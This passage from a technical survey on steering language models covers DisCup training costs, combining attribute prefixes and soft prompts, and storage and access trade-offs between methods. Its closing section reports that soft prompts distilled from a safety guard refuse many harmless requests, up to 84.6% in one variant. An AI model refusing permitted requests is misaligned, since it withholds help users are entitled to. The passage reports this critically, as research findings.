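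The simplest program runs the discriminator over the whole text so far, 10.5 tokens on average here, for each of the 70 candidates. Zhang and Song's discriminator is a copy of GPT-2 small and reads from left to right, so the keys and values of the earlier tokens are the same for every candidate. A program can cache them and process only the candidate itself. This would not work with a discriminator that reads in both directions, as BERT does.

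The second saving, which is larger still over a long run, comes from storing the candidates and their scores after the first epoch. They are the same in every epoch because the frozen model, the discriminator and the training texts never change. At eight bytes for each candidate and its score, 7 million pairs take up 56 megabytes.

The table gives the estimated total work over six epochs as a multiple of plain training. The estimates assume that work is proportional to tokens times weights, that a backward pass takes as much work as two forward passes, and that the soft prompt has ten vectors. The discriminator has 117 million weights and GPT-2 large has 774 million. The last column is for the same discriminator with a frozen model of 8 billion weights.

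| Training | GPT-2 large | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DisCup, every candidate scored from scratch | 26 | 3.6 |
| DisCup, with cached keys and values | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| DisCup, cached, with scores stored after the first epoch | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Zhang and Song mention neither saving, so their runs may have been closer to the second row than the last. With 200 tokens per text instead of 20, the simplest program does about 96 times as much discriminator work, while the cached version does ten times as much.

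A different kind of discriminator might reduce the computation further. GeDi's discriminator is a small language model that estimates the probability of each possible next token under the wanted and the unwanted attribute, so two runs over a text would score the whole vocabulary at every position. Zhang and Song did not train a soft prompt with this kind of discriminator.

Storing scores does not work for every method. Ajwani and colleagues trained soft prompts using the gradients of a discriminator, which scored text that the steered model had just written. That text changes whenever the soft prompt does, so every training step requires generating and scoring new text.

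### From passes to hours

Zhang and Song report training for six epochs on a single A6000 but don't say how many hours it took. Later comparisons that include DisCup measured other things, such as parameter counts, memory and generation time. The discriminator's computing time can still be roughly estimated. If the processor sustains 10 trillion operations per second and the discriminator needs two operations per weight for each token, 42 million scorings from scratch would take just under three hours. Caching keys and values would reduce this to about 16 minutes, and storing scores as well would reduce it to under three minutes.

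Searching for good settings, such as prompt length, can take longer than any single training run. *All You Need is One* (2025) compared total training times, including this search, on six comprehension tasks with T5-Base. Ordinary prompt-tuning took 8.8 times as long as the paper's own method, which doesn't need the search.

DisCup adds two more settings to search. Zhang and Song tried six values of $k$, from 10 to 110, and four temperatures, which makes 24 runs per attribute if they tried every combination. On the example data, one stored table of 11 million scores would serve all 24 runs, because the scores do not depend on the temperature and the 110 most likely tokens include those needed for every smaller $k$. Scoring the tokens afresh for each run would take about 860 million scorings. The same table would also serve the opposite sentiment, because DisCup uses the same texts for both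 and takes one minus the score for the unwanted attribute.

In reinforcement learning, where the model has to write new text throughout training, a discriminator can add little to the computation. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) used one to reward individual tokens while training a model with four billion weights. The discriminator took 117.9 of 1,511.3 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), which added 8.5% to the computation needed without it. Generating text took 77% of the total. This discriminator judged only the tokens that the model had written, not 70 alternatives to each as in DisCup, so the percentage does not carry over to DisCup.

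### The labels, and a cheaper way to use them

The discriminator needs labelled examples and training of its own. For sentiment, by the same arithmetic as before, one epoch on 8,500 short sentences takes about 3% of the compute of a plain soft-prompt run. If the labels don't already exist, a person labelling 8,500 sentences at ten seconds each needs about 24 hours, several times longer than any of the single runs estimated above. Labelled examples for toxicity are harder to collect because toxic comments are rare. Zhang and Song trained their discriminator on data from a public collection with about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million others.

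The texts used to train the soft prompt need no labels. A set of 1,000 was enough for competitive control, and at 20 tokens per text it requires only 1.4 million discriminator scorings per epoch.

Shi, Cai and Yang (2024), in *LiFi*, used a classifier with much less computation. They trained it on the 8,500 labelled film-review sentences, ran it once over each of about 450,000 unlabelled ones, and then discarded it. Those 450,000 scorings are about a hundredth of the 42 million in the DisCup example. The scores gave a set of adapters a measure of how positive or negative each training sentence was. On GPT-2 medium, 99.2% of LiFi's continuations of neutral openings were positive, against 83.7% for DisCup. For negative openings, the figures were 88.4% and 26.9%.

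However, the adapters learned to reproduce film reviews. Of the four sentiment samples that Shi and colleagues print, three turn into remarks about a film, including one that opens with "The worst of it all" and becomes praise for a romantic comedy. The classifier that scored the outputs was also trained on film reviews, so it probably scores such text too highly. Scoring whole sentences takes little compute, but it gives the model no alternatives to the words in those sentences. DisCup provides such alternatives by computing 70 scores per token.

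### Generation time

This has to be weighed against the time saved whenever the model generates text. Four groups timed generation with trained vectors and with decoding-time guidance. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time the frozen model takes alone.

| Timed by | Frozen model | Trained vectors | GeDi | DExperts | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Song | GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 48 |
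| Qian and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 1.3 | 1.9 | – | 22 |
| *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* | GPT-2 medium | 1.0 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 1.25 | – | 1.9 | – |

The groups agree that trained vectors add at most about a quarter to generation time and that guidance roughly doubles or triples it, with PPLM far slower. Shi and colleagues also timed a method that applies a discriminator to the candidates at every step of generation, much as DisCup does in training. It took 4.7 times as long as the frozen model. Zhang and Song measured 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens with DisCup, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2 large alone, 1.86 for GeDi, 2.54 for DExperts and 37.39 for PPLM.

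The re-test by Lorandi and Belz contradicts this order. They report 0.50 seconds per text for DisCup, 0.19 for DExperts, 2.84 for GeDi and 37.42 for PPLM. DExperts runs three models the size of GPT-2 large for every token, so it should not be faster than DisCup, which runs one. Both systems wrote up to 20 tokens with GPT-2 large, so neither length nor model size explains the gap.

Batching is a likelier cause. Lorandi and Belz ran each team's code unmodified, and a script that processes 32 texts at once records a much shorter time per text than one that processes them one at a time. Steering also seems to have been turned off in their DExperts run, which would have shortened the run if the code then skipped the two extra models. GeDi's time isn't comparable either, because it steered the larger GPT-2 XL and generated up to 100 tokens. Per token, GeDi took 0.028 seconds and DisCup 0.025.

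Memory use is less disputed. Lorandi and Belz list about 5 gigabytes for DisCup with both sentiments and 9.2 for DExperts. Even DisCup's figure looks too high, because it includes 0.9 gigabytes for each sentiment, whereas ten vectors need about 51 kilobytes. The published files probably still contain material needed only for training.

### The break-even point

Suppose the discriminator adds ten GPU-hours in all, for its own training, the scoring and a few trial runs. That is generous, given the estimates above. With $H$ extra GPU-hours and $s$ seconds saved per text, the extra training pays for itself after

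$$N=\frac{3600\,H}{s}$$

texts. DisCup saves 1.6 seconds per text against DExperts, so $N$ is 36,000 divided by 1.6, or 22,500. The table repeats this estimate for other methods, using Zhang and Song's times. Its fourth row is a simple alternative in which the frozen model writes new drafts until a classifier accepts one. After a neutral opening this takes two drafts on average. The row ignores the classifier's own time.

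| Alternative to DisCup | Seconds per 20-token text | Texts needed to repay ten GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37.39 | 990 |
| DExperts | 2.54 | 22,500 |
| GeDi | 1.86 | 39,000 |
| Frozen model, redrafted until positive | 1.56 | 58,000 |
| Plain soft prompt | about 0.94 | never |

These break-even points depend heavily on text length and batching. The saving grows with length, so at 200 tokens per text the break-even against DExperts falls to about 2,250 texts. If a server writes 32 texts at once in the time it takes to write one, the saving per text shrinks to 0.05 seconds and the break-even rises to 720,000. The calculation also leaves out the training of the steering models in DExperts and GeDi, which favours those two methods.

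### When the extra training pays

A discriminator saves no time compared with a plain soft prompt, so the only reason to add one is better text. At two dollars per GPU-hour, ten hours cost twenty dollars. Zhang and Song's results suggest that a discriminator leads to far fewer irrelevant words about film and much better control when the opening runs against the target attribute. That is worth the cost for a developer who already has a good classifier and whose users will write about clinics, football and software.

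Contrastive training is harder to justify when plain training already works. On the four news topics, it took four times as much work and raised control by six points. It makes sense to train the plain vectors first, which takes a few hours at most, and to read a few hundred of their outputs on unfamiliar subjects before building anything else.

A developer who needs only a few hundred cheerful texts is better off skipping training and redrafting with the frozen model, or using decoding-time guidance if the openings are gloomy. For a developer who does train but has no labelled data, the contrastive loss is the better place to start because it needs less computation. With 24 examples for each of two sentiments, it takes only 96 passes per epoch, and those 48 examples can be written by hand in an afternoon.

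## Controlling several attributes at once

A developer who already has vectors for positive sentiment may also want the text to be about business. After the doctors' opening, "and the clinic has cut its waiting times" is positive but not about business, while "who cost the clinic more than the state pays" is about business but not positive. A continuation such as "whose visits have given the clinic its first profitable year" is both.

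Training a set of vectors for each combination of sentiment and topic would need texts labelled with both, and such collections are rare. With two sentiments and fourteen topics, it would also need 28 sets. Training one set per attribute takes only 16, and the developer can then place one sentiment set and one topic set in front of the same opening. However, separately trained vectors interfere with each other when the model uses them together.

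### Joining two prefixes

Qian and colleagues used their contrastive prefixes to control sentiment and topic together. The training of these prefixes also penalises them for assigning high probability to texts with other labels. They trained the sentiment prefixes on Amazon product reviews and the topic prefixes on the fourteen encyclopaedia classes, joined a ten-position prefix of each kind, and had GPT-2 medium continue 20 short openings. The written prompt in the table named both attributes, as in "This is a negative review on" followed by the topic.

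| Steering | Negative sentiment / topic (%) | Perplexity | Positive sentiment / topic (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 / 7.2 | 14.1 | 41.5 / 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Written prompt | 75.1 / 44.1 | 18.3 | 66.7 / 43.6 | 18.3 |
| Joined prefixes | 66.0 / 64.9 | 18.2 | 81.8 / 71.2 | 16.8 |
| Prefixes trained together | 81.2 / 76.9 | 41.3 | 88.9 / 73.1 | 38.5 |

The joined prefixes control topic much better than the written prompt. But contrastive topic prefixes alone reached 90.3%, and joining them with sentiment prefixes lowered this by 19 to 25 points. Perplexity also fell, from 35.4 for the topic prefixes alone to 17 or 18. Both changes suggest that the sentiment prefix weakened the topic prefix's influence.

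The attention formula explains part of this. Suppose that, before normalisation, the sentiment prefix has a weight of 1 and the text has a weight of 4, so the prefix gets 1/5 of the attention. Adding a topic prefix with a weight of 1 lowers that share to 1/6. If the topic prefix's keys match the query strongly and its weight is 5, the share falls to 1/10. The layer's output then differs from the outputs either prefix was trained with, and the next layer computes its queries from it.

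The order of the two prefixes made no difference in these experiments. The formula predicts this, because the sum over fixed keys and values is the same in either order.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, measured how the disturbance grows. They compared a layer's output $H$ for two separately trained sets of vectors, $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$, with its output for two sets trained together on texts with both labels, $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$:

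$$\text{MI}\approx\big\|H(x,\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2)-H(x,\tilde\phi_1,\tilde\phi_2)\big\|.$$

On restaurant reviews from Yelp, this mutual interference increased with every layer that held a prefix. Soft prompts, which are inserted only once, interfered less. For plain prefixes, sentiment control fell from 84.8% with one prefix to 47.5% with two, which is no better than chance, and perplexity rose from 22 to 147. Qian and colleagues' prefixes had degraded far less, perhaps because of their contrastive training or because the two groups used different models. No experiment separates these two explanations.

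To fix this, Qian and colleagues trained the prefixes for both attributes together, on texts that each have only one label. A product review has a sentiment label but no topic label, so a second network, a copy of GPT-2 with one extra layer, predicts which topic prefix to use with it. Training started from the separately trained prefixes, updated only the second network for 80,000 steps, and then updated the prefixes and the second network together for another 80,000. Removing the contrastive loss lowered topic control for negative texts from 76.9% to 38.1%.

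Joint training raised sentiment control by 15 points and topic control by 12 for negative texts, compared with 7 and 2 for positive texts. Perplexity more than doubled in both cases. Qian and colleagues consider the loss of quality acceptable, but the gain for positive texts looks too small to justify it.

### Soft prompts and a trained connector

Soft prompts also clash because joining them changes how the model processes the second one. *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained soft prompts of 128 vectors for the smallest GPT-2, one for each of two sentiments and three kinds of food, all on Yelp restaurant reviews. When two prompts were joined, the second attended to the first in the frozen layers, so its keys and values in later layers differed from those in training. Its position numbers also changed.

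As a result, the order of the prompts affected control. With the prompts for negative sentiment and American food, sentiment control was 80.1% when the sentiment prompt came second, next to the opening, and 76.9% when it came first. Food control was higher by a similar amount when the sentiment prompt came first.

Yang and colleagues' first fix, which needs no training, blocks attention from the second prompt to the first and restarts the second prompt's position numbers at 1. Each prompt then has the same keys and values as in training, and the order of the prompts has no effect. Averaged over all six combinations, this raised food control from 64.5% to 70.1% and left sentiment control at about 88%.

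The second fix is a connector, another 128 trained vectors between the two prompts and the opening. A review with a food label has no sentiment label, so a classifier predicts it. The frozen model receives the matching sentiment prompt, the food prompt, the connector and the review, and only the connector is trained. Sentiment control reached 93.0% and food control 81.3%, close to the 93.8% and 83.9% reached with single prompts. Perplexity stayed near 53, compared with 46 for single prompts.

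The connector also helped with a pair of attributes that Yang and colleagues left out of its training, positive sentiment and Mexican food in restaurant reviews. It scored 89.9% on average, against 87.5% for the untrained repair and 91.6% for a connector trained on that pair. The 2.4-point gain over the untrained repair is weak evidence because it comes from one pair and one random seed. The classifier that scored the food types is also imperfect, with an F1 of 83.4 on real reviews.

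All the prompts in *Tailor* were trained on restaurant reviews, which probably made them easier to combine, because any subject matter the sentiment prompt picked up also suited the food prompt. A sentiment prompt trained on film reviews and a topic prompt trained on business news would pull the text towards different subjects, and Yang and colleagues did not test such a pair.

### Gates, a shared space and a task prefix

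Huang and colleagues' method, Prompt Gating, still trains each set of vectors separately but limits how strongly each set can act. It puts soft-prompt vectors at the embedding layer. In each later encoder layer, after the attention step, it adds more trained vectors to the activations at those positions and multiplies the sum by trained gates between 0 and 1.

The motivation for the gates is a proof that the lower bound on interference in an attention layer rises with the size of the vectors. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee less interference, but an ablation supports the design. When Huang and colleagues removed the function that keeps the gates between 0 and 1, topic control with two attributes fell from 75.0% to 61.0%.

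Two other methods compute a single prefix for the whole combination. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) introduced the system that Lorandi and Belz call Multi CTG in their re-test. The system maps texts with different attributes into one learned space, searches for a point where the requested attributes intersect, and turns that point into a prefix.

Averaging the attributes' centres would be simpler but can miss the region where the attributes overlap. Suppose that, along one direction of the space, positive texts cluster at 0 and 6, and business texts cluster at 6 and 20. The centres are 3 and 13, and their average is 8, where there are no texts of either kind, even though the two attributes overlap at 6.

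Prior CTG, from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), instead transforms the space with a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that maps the irregular clusters to simpler shapes in which attributes are easier to combine. Because the function is invertible, the system can map the chosen point back to the original space and build a prefix from it.

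In *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) avoid the problem by training one prefix for the task, such as describing a table, together with a small extra prefix for each attribute value. Every training example has all its attribute labels. One network produces both kinds of prefix during training; using separate networks made training unstable.

With four attributes, including output length relative to input length, Clive and colleagues' method raised BART-large's score on a sentence-simplification test from 40.1 to 43.6, matching a fully fine-tuned model with the same four controls. When it generated descriptions of facts, its gains over an ordinary prefix were under one BLEU point. They measured the quality of the output, not how often it had the requested attributes, so their results can't be compared with the others. Their method also requires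 fully labelled data.

Huang and colleagues compared most of the other approaches on Yelp reviews with two sentiments and three kinds of food. Each cell shows the score for controlling one attribute, followed by the score for controlling two.

| Method | Sentiment (%) | Food type (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts, joined | 54.1 → 48.3 | 56.9 → 48.1 | 47.7 → 40.9 |
| Prefixes, joined | 84.8 → 47.5 | 78.5 → 69.1 | 22.3 → 147.5 |
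| Tailor | 88.8 → 80.7 | 78.7 → 68.7 | 31.8 → 40.3 |
| Multi CTG | 94.6 → 77.5 | 81.9 → 67.0 | 32.9 → 52.6 |
| Prompt Gating | 95.7 → 84.8 | 83.0 → 75.0 | 21.6 → 21.8 |

The soft prompts lost little control when attributes were combined because they had little at the start. Prompt Gating scored best with two attributes, but it lost about nine points on average, as *Tailor* did. Its lead in control therefore comes mostly from having stronger vectors before they were combined. Its fluency did not drop.

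The gap widened with more attributes. When Huang and colleagues added tense (past or present) and then keywords the text had to include, joined prefixes matched the requested sentiment 37% of the time and the tense 19% of the time, compared with 75% and 60% for Prompt Gating. Adding tense took 6.3 hours of training for Prompt Gating and 30.1 for Multi CTG, which has to be retrained from the start. In a translation test, joining constraints in the same way lowered the BLEU score of prefixes by 36 points, to 0.4, while LoRA adapters lost 11 points and soft prompts about one.

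### Both attributes in the same text

All these scores measure each attribute separately and then average the results, which makes control look better than it is. For example, a system that always gets the sentiment right but ignores which of four topics was requested would average 62.5%, though only 25% of its texts would have both requested attributes. Lorandi and Belz therefore also counted the texts that had both, using a majority vote of three classifiers to judge each attribute. They tested every combination of two sentiments and four topics.

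| System | Both right (%) | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Average (%) | Distinct-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 53.9 | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 17.9 |
| PPLM | 51.9 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 32.5 |
| LLaMa2 70B chat, plain instruction | 48.4 | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 18.3 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, plain instruction | 29.3 | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 24.2 |
| Multi CTG | 12.5 | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 6.3 |

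Prior CTG would score 75.2% under the published scoring method, but only slightly more than half of its texts had both attributes. Lorandi and Belz rank PPLM first in their discussion, although Prior CTG is two points ahead in their table. PPLM's figure also needs caution, because PPLM was probably scored only on the easiest topic.

Multi CTG's re-test scores are exactly what a system that ignored the request would get: 50% for sentiment, 25% for topic and 12.5% for both. Huang and colleagues got 77.5% and 67.0% from the same method on restaurant reviews, so a fault in the re-test's set-up is more likely than a failure of the method. The re-test can't show which of the two systems combines attributes better.

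For the other systems, the strict score is close to the product of the two separate scores. For Prior CTG, the product is 55.5% (0.855 × 0.649) and the strict score is 53.9%. For LLaMa2, the figures are 48.8% and 48.4%. Failures on sentiment and topic therefore seem to be nearly independent, so multiplying the separate scores gives a rough estimate of the strict score for older results. By this estimate, Qian and colleagues' joined prefixes would produce both attributes in about 43% of negative and 58% of positive texts, and their joint training would do so in 62% and 65%. *Tailor* would score about 57% with simple joining and 76% with its connector.

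By the same majority vote in the re-test, handling two requests at once instead of one lowers Prior CTG's score from 92.4% to 85.5% on sentiment and from 82.7% to 64.9% on topic. LLaMa2's scores barely fall, from 89.1% to 87.6% on sentiment and from 56.0% to 55.7% on topic. LLaMa2 is weak at topic control even with one request, though newer models may well handle it better.

Variety also falls with two attributes. Prior CTG's distinct-2 is 17.9, against 38.8 for sentiment alone and 47.9 for topic alone. Longer texts may explain some of this, since Prior CTG took 3.5 seconds per text with two attributes but about 0.3 with one. However, LLaMa2's distinct-2 also fell, from 32.3 to 18.3, while its time per text hardly changed. Asking for two attributes may therefore reduce variety whatever the method. PPLM stayed at 32.5, but it had the weakest sentiment control of the three leading systems.

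### Tokens that a model learns to combine

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* applies the idea of a trained connector to newer models. Each behaviour has one trained embedding, called a steering token, which is placed after the user's question rather than before it.

The frozen model first answers a question with a written instruction attached, such as "Answer in French". It then processes the question with the steering token in place of the instruction, and training adjusts the token until the two sets of next-word probabilities match. Each token starts as the average embedding of its instruction's words and is trained on 50,000 questions, with ten paraphrases of the instruction.

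The second stage freezes these tokens and trains one more embedding, a joining token that goes between them. This time the written instructions name two behaviours. A penalty keeps the joining token's direction different from those of the behaviour tokens, so that it can't become a copy of one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.1% with the penalty and 66.9% without it.

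The experiments cover fifteen behaviours that a program can check, each concerning the answer's language, length in words, letter case or number of sentences. Four of them (German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences) had their own tokens but were not used to train the joining token. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. "Held out" combinations include at least one of these four behaviours.

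| Steering | Pairs, familiar (%) | Pairs, held out (%) | Triples, familiar (%) | Triples, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| With the ordinary word "and" between them | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| With the joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Joining token and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
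| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The joining token matters, and it carries over to triples even though it was trained only on pairs. The drop on held-out combinations is partly due to those combinations being harder, since written instructions, which involve no training on combinations, also do worse on them. For example, German with title case is awkward because German already capitalises every noun.

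The comparison with LoRA is less fair than it looks, because the adapters were trained separately and then merged, with no second stage to teach them to work together. The fair comparison is with steering tokens placed side by side, which did about as well as the adapters on familiar combinations and much better on held-out ones.

The tokens' advantage over written instructions depends on the model. The paper tested eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM3, OLMo and Gemma 3 families. On held-out triples, the tokens beat instructions by 6.6 points with Qwen3-14B, but trailed slightly with Llama 3 8B (39.5% against 40.2%) and Gemma 3 4B (18.8% against 21.1%). Combining the two was the most reliable choice, and raised Llama 3 8B to 52.9%.

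Token order remained a problem with three behaviours, as the best and worst orders differed by more than 20 points on average in Qwen3-8B, compared with 15 to 18 for written instructions. With a fourth behaviour, answering in JSON, the score for the tokens alone fell to 53.5% in Qwen3-14B, below the 64.4% for written instructions.

The fifteen behaviours don't include sentiment or topic, which the paper leaves to future work. The method should in principle work for both, because its first stage needs only a model that follows the written request. This would still need testing, because tokens for "cheerful" and "about business" might not combine as well as those for "French" and "under 50 words". Wording and subject overlap far more than language and length do.

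### Adding an attribute and testing for interference

Suppose the developer has a cheerful prefix that works and now trains a second one for business.

1. Score each prefix alone on the same 500 openings, and score a written instruction that names both attributes. If the instruction wins, the second prefix isn't needed.
2. Join the prefixes and count the texts that have both attributes. If the single scores were 83% and 90%, their product is 75%, and a count of 50% puts the cost of interference at about 25 points. With 500 texts per condition, a gap of less than six points could be chance.
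3. Check which attribute lost control. With soft prompts, repeat the test in the other order.
4. Join the cheerful prefix to a neutral one of the same length, trained on mixed texts that share no attribute. If sentiment control falls as far as it did with the business prefix, the cause is lost attention. If it falls only with the business prefix, the two prefixes disagree about content, and training texts on more varied subjects may help.
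5. Compare perplexity and distinct-2 with the single-prefix results, using texts cut to the same length.

For a few hundred texts, the easiest fix is again to redraft until a text passes, which takes 2.3 drafts on average at a strict score of 43%. With soft prompts, it is also easy to try blocking attention between them and renumbering their positions. A connector is the next option because it leaves the existing prompts unchanged. Joint training is the last resort because it must be repeated for every new attribute.

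Adding a third attribute requires repeating the test on the pairs that already worked, because each added attribute takes attention from the others. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs, too many to check by hand, so the developer can test the pairs that users request most and a random sample of the rest. Testing the connector on a few pairs left out of its training shows whether it will handle combinations that users haven't requested yet.

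## Choosing between trained vectors, written prompts, adapters and activation steering

Written prompts take the least work of these methods, and they are much more effective with a model that follows instructions. A developer can type "Continue this text in a cheerful tone", and the other methods are worth the extra work only if they outperform that prompt. Which of those methods are available depends on how much access the developer has to the model.

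### Access and cost

A written prompt requires only a way to send text to the model. The simplest kind of activation steering requires access to the model's internals but no training. The developer runs the model on texts with and without the desired attribute and averages one layer's activations over each group. During generation, the developer adds the difference between the two averages to that layer's activations. Soft prompts, prefixes and adapters all require gradients for training.

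The table compares what a developer stores for each attribute in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries. A LoRA adapter's size depends on its rank. The LoRA figures come from *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, and the others follow from the model's dimensions.

| Method | Access it needs | Numbers to store per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Text | None |
| Steering vector in one layer | Activations | 4,096 |
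| Soft prompt, 100 vectors | Gradients for training, input embeddings for use | 410,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Gradients for training, weights for use | 4.2 million |
| Prefix, 32 positions | Gradients for training, keys and values for use | 8.4 million |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Gradients for training, weights for use | 33.6 million |

Training texts are now cheap because a language model can write them. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated examples with GPT-4o mini for less than $0.00006 each. They used 144 examples per attribute, so the data for each attribute cost under a cent. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* used 50,000 examples per behaviour, which is still affordable. The larger expense is the developer's time spent testing the result and repeating the training whenever the model changes.

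### Why a prefix may fail in a newer model

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes prefix-tuning's poor results to the same competition for attention that may worsen carry-over. A long prefix overwhelms a six-word opening, and a short one has little effect in a long conversation, so no single prefix length suits both.

In the paper's measurements, prefixes changed the internal representations of Qwen2.5-3B more than LoRA did. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the representations before and after training scored 0.998 with LoRA, 0.824 with a prefix of 32 positions and 0.796 with one of 64. Petrov and colleagues' result, that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the text's tokens within one layer, suggests a different explanation, that the prefix changes too little, but these measurements count against that explanation. The two findings are compatible because small changes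 in each layer's output add up over many layers.

The redesign starts from the split of a head's output into a part from the text and a part from the prefix. It replaces the varying share $\lambda$ with a constant, approximates the prefix's keys and values by a matrix, and then trains that matrix directly. After some simplification, the output is

$$o=o_{\text{text}}+\phi(q)^{\top}M,$$

where $M$ is the trained matrix and $\phi$ is a simple function of each entry of the query $q$. The paper mostly uses a function that leaves positive numbers alone and squeezes negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. If a query has the entries 2 and −1, the function gives 2 and −0.63, and the layer adds twice the first row of $M$ minus 0.63 times the second. The text keeps its full weight, and the addition does not shrink as the text grows.

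The resulting method hardly uses a prefix, because it adds no positions to the input and its trained parameters are inside every attention layer, as an adapter's are. Its success is therefore evidence about the weaknesses of ordinary prefixes, and gives little reason to train one.

The main tests use one training example per label. The models had to name the emotion in a Reddit comment (28 labels), the category of an encyclopaedia entry (14) or the answer to a question about dates (6). LoRA+ is LoRA with separate learning rates for its two matrices. The table shows accuracy in percent.

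| Test and model | Ordinary prefix | LoRA | LoRA+ | Full fine-tuning | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, LLaMA2-7B | 5.6 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Categories, LLaMA2-7B | 61.3 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Dates, LLaMA2-7B | 21.3 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B | 21.2 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Categories, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
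| Dates, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

On average, the redesign beats LoRA by eight points but LoRA+ by only about three. With LLaMA2, the ordinary prefix scored close to guessing on emotions and dates, which looks more like failed training than a modest weakness in the method.

The training settings give some reason for suspicion, because every method used the same constant learning rate of 0.00002 for 4,000 steps of two examples each. There were six training examples for the dates, so each model saw each one about 1,300 times.

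In larger tests, the paper compared the redesign only with LoRA. After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques of worked solutions, the redesign scored 62.5% on a set of university-level problems and LoRA scored 23.9%. That gap is large for two small trainable modules, so LoRA may not have been well tuned. On the 2024 AIME contest, the redesign scored 23.3% and LoRA 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The paper describes its method as a proof of concept and leaves further tests on larger models to future work.

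### A safety filter in 100 vectors

In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (June 2026), Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm's research group reached a much more favourable conclusion about soft prompts. In a common arrangement, a guard model checks each answer and replaces unsafe ones with a fixed refusal. A phone has little room for two models, so the researchers trained 100 soft-prompt vectors to make one model behave like the pair.

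For each training prompt, the frozen model writes an answer without the vectors, and the guard estimates the probability $\alpha$ that the answer is safe. Let $\ell_y$ be the log-probability that the model with the vectors gives to this answer, and $\ell_r$ the log-probability it gives to the refusal. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\max\!\big(0,\ \log\alpha-\ell_y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max\!\big(0,\ \log(1-\alpha)-\ell_r\big).$$

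If the guard gives an answer a 95% probability of being safe, the term for the refusal has a weight of only 0.05, and it stops contributing to the loss once the refusal's probability reaches 5%. If the guard gives the answer a 98% probability of being unsafe, training pushes the refusal's probability towards 98%. The guard supplies the labels, so the prompts don't need to come with any.

Alfarra and colleagues derive this loss from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. They prove that a small distance guarantees similar average scores on any bounded test, including a safety test. However, the guarantee applies to the distance, and this loss is an easier substitute for it.

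The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight. The soft prompts were trained in one pass over either 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, or 5,000 from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. The main test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and an 8-billion-weight guard model judged the answers.

On the smallest Llama model, 71% of answers were safe without protection and 99% were safe with a guard. The soft prompt achieved a good part of this gain. On the 3-billion-weight Llama model and on Gemma 2, it raised safety by about 20% and added less than 10% to the computation per token, while the guard added 39% on that Llama model and 54% on Gemma 2.

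Alfarra and colleagues compared soft prompts with LoRA adapters and steering vectors, training all three with the same loss on two Llama models and trying seven learning rates for each. Soft prompts were the safest at every learning rate, sometimes by more than 20 points over LoRA. The steering vector, a single vector in layer 13, made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe.

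The size of the gain depends on which guard model judges the responses. The guard in the main test belongs to the same family as the one used in training. A guard from a different developer rated the two Llama models 92.3% and 95.8% safe before any training, and 98.3% and 98.5% safe with the soft prompts. These gains of 6.0 and 2.7 points are smaller than those in the main test.

The soft prompt also made the model somewhat less helpful. The table gives results in percent for the Llama model with 3 billion weights. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions about format and wording, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In the last column, lower is better. The KL version replaces the loss above with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

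| Set-up | IFEval | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.4 | 52.5 | 27.3 |
| Model with guard | – | – | 35.9 |
| Soft prompt, loss above | 53.5 | 48.5 | 36.1 |
| Soft prompt, KL version | 57.0 | 45.1 | 84.6 |

The soft prompt refused harmless requests about as often as the pair it imitated, so it copied the guard's excessive caution along with its protection. The KL version had comparable safety scores but refused most harmless requests, probably because its loss has no switch-off point and a short refusal is the easiest thing for 100 vectors to learn.

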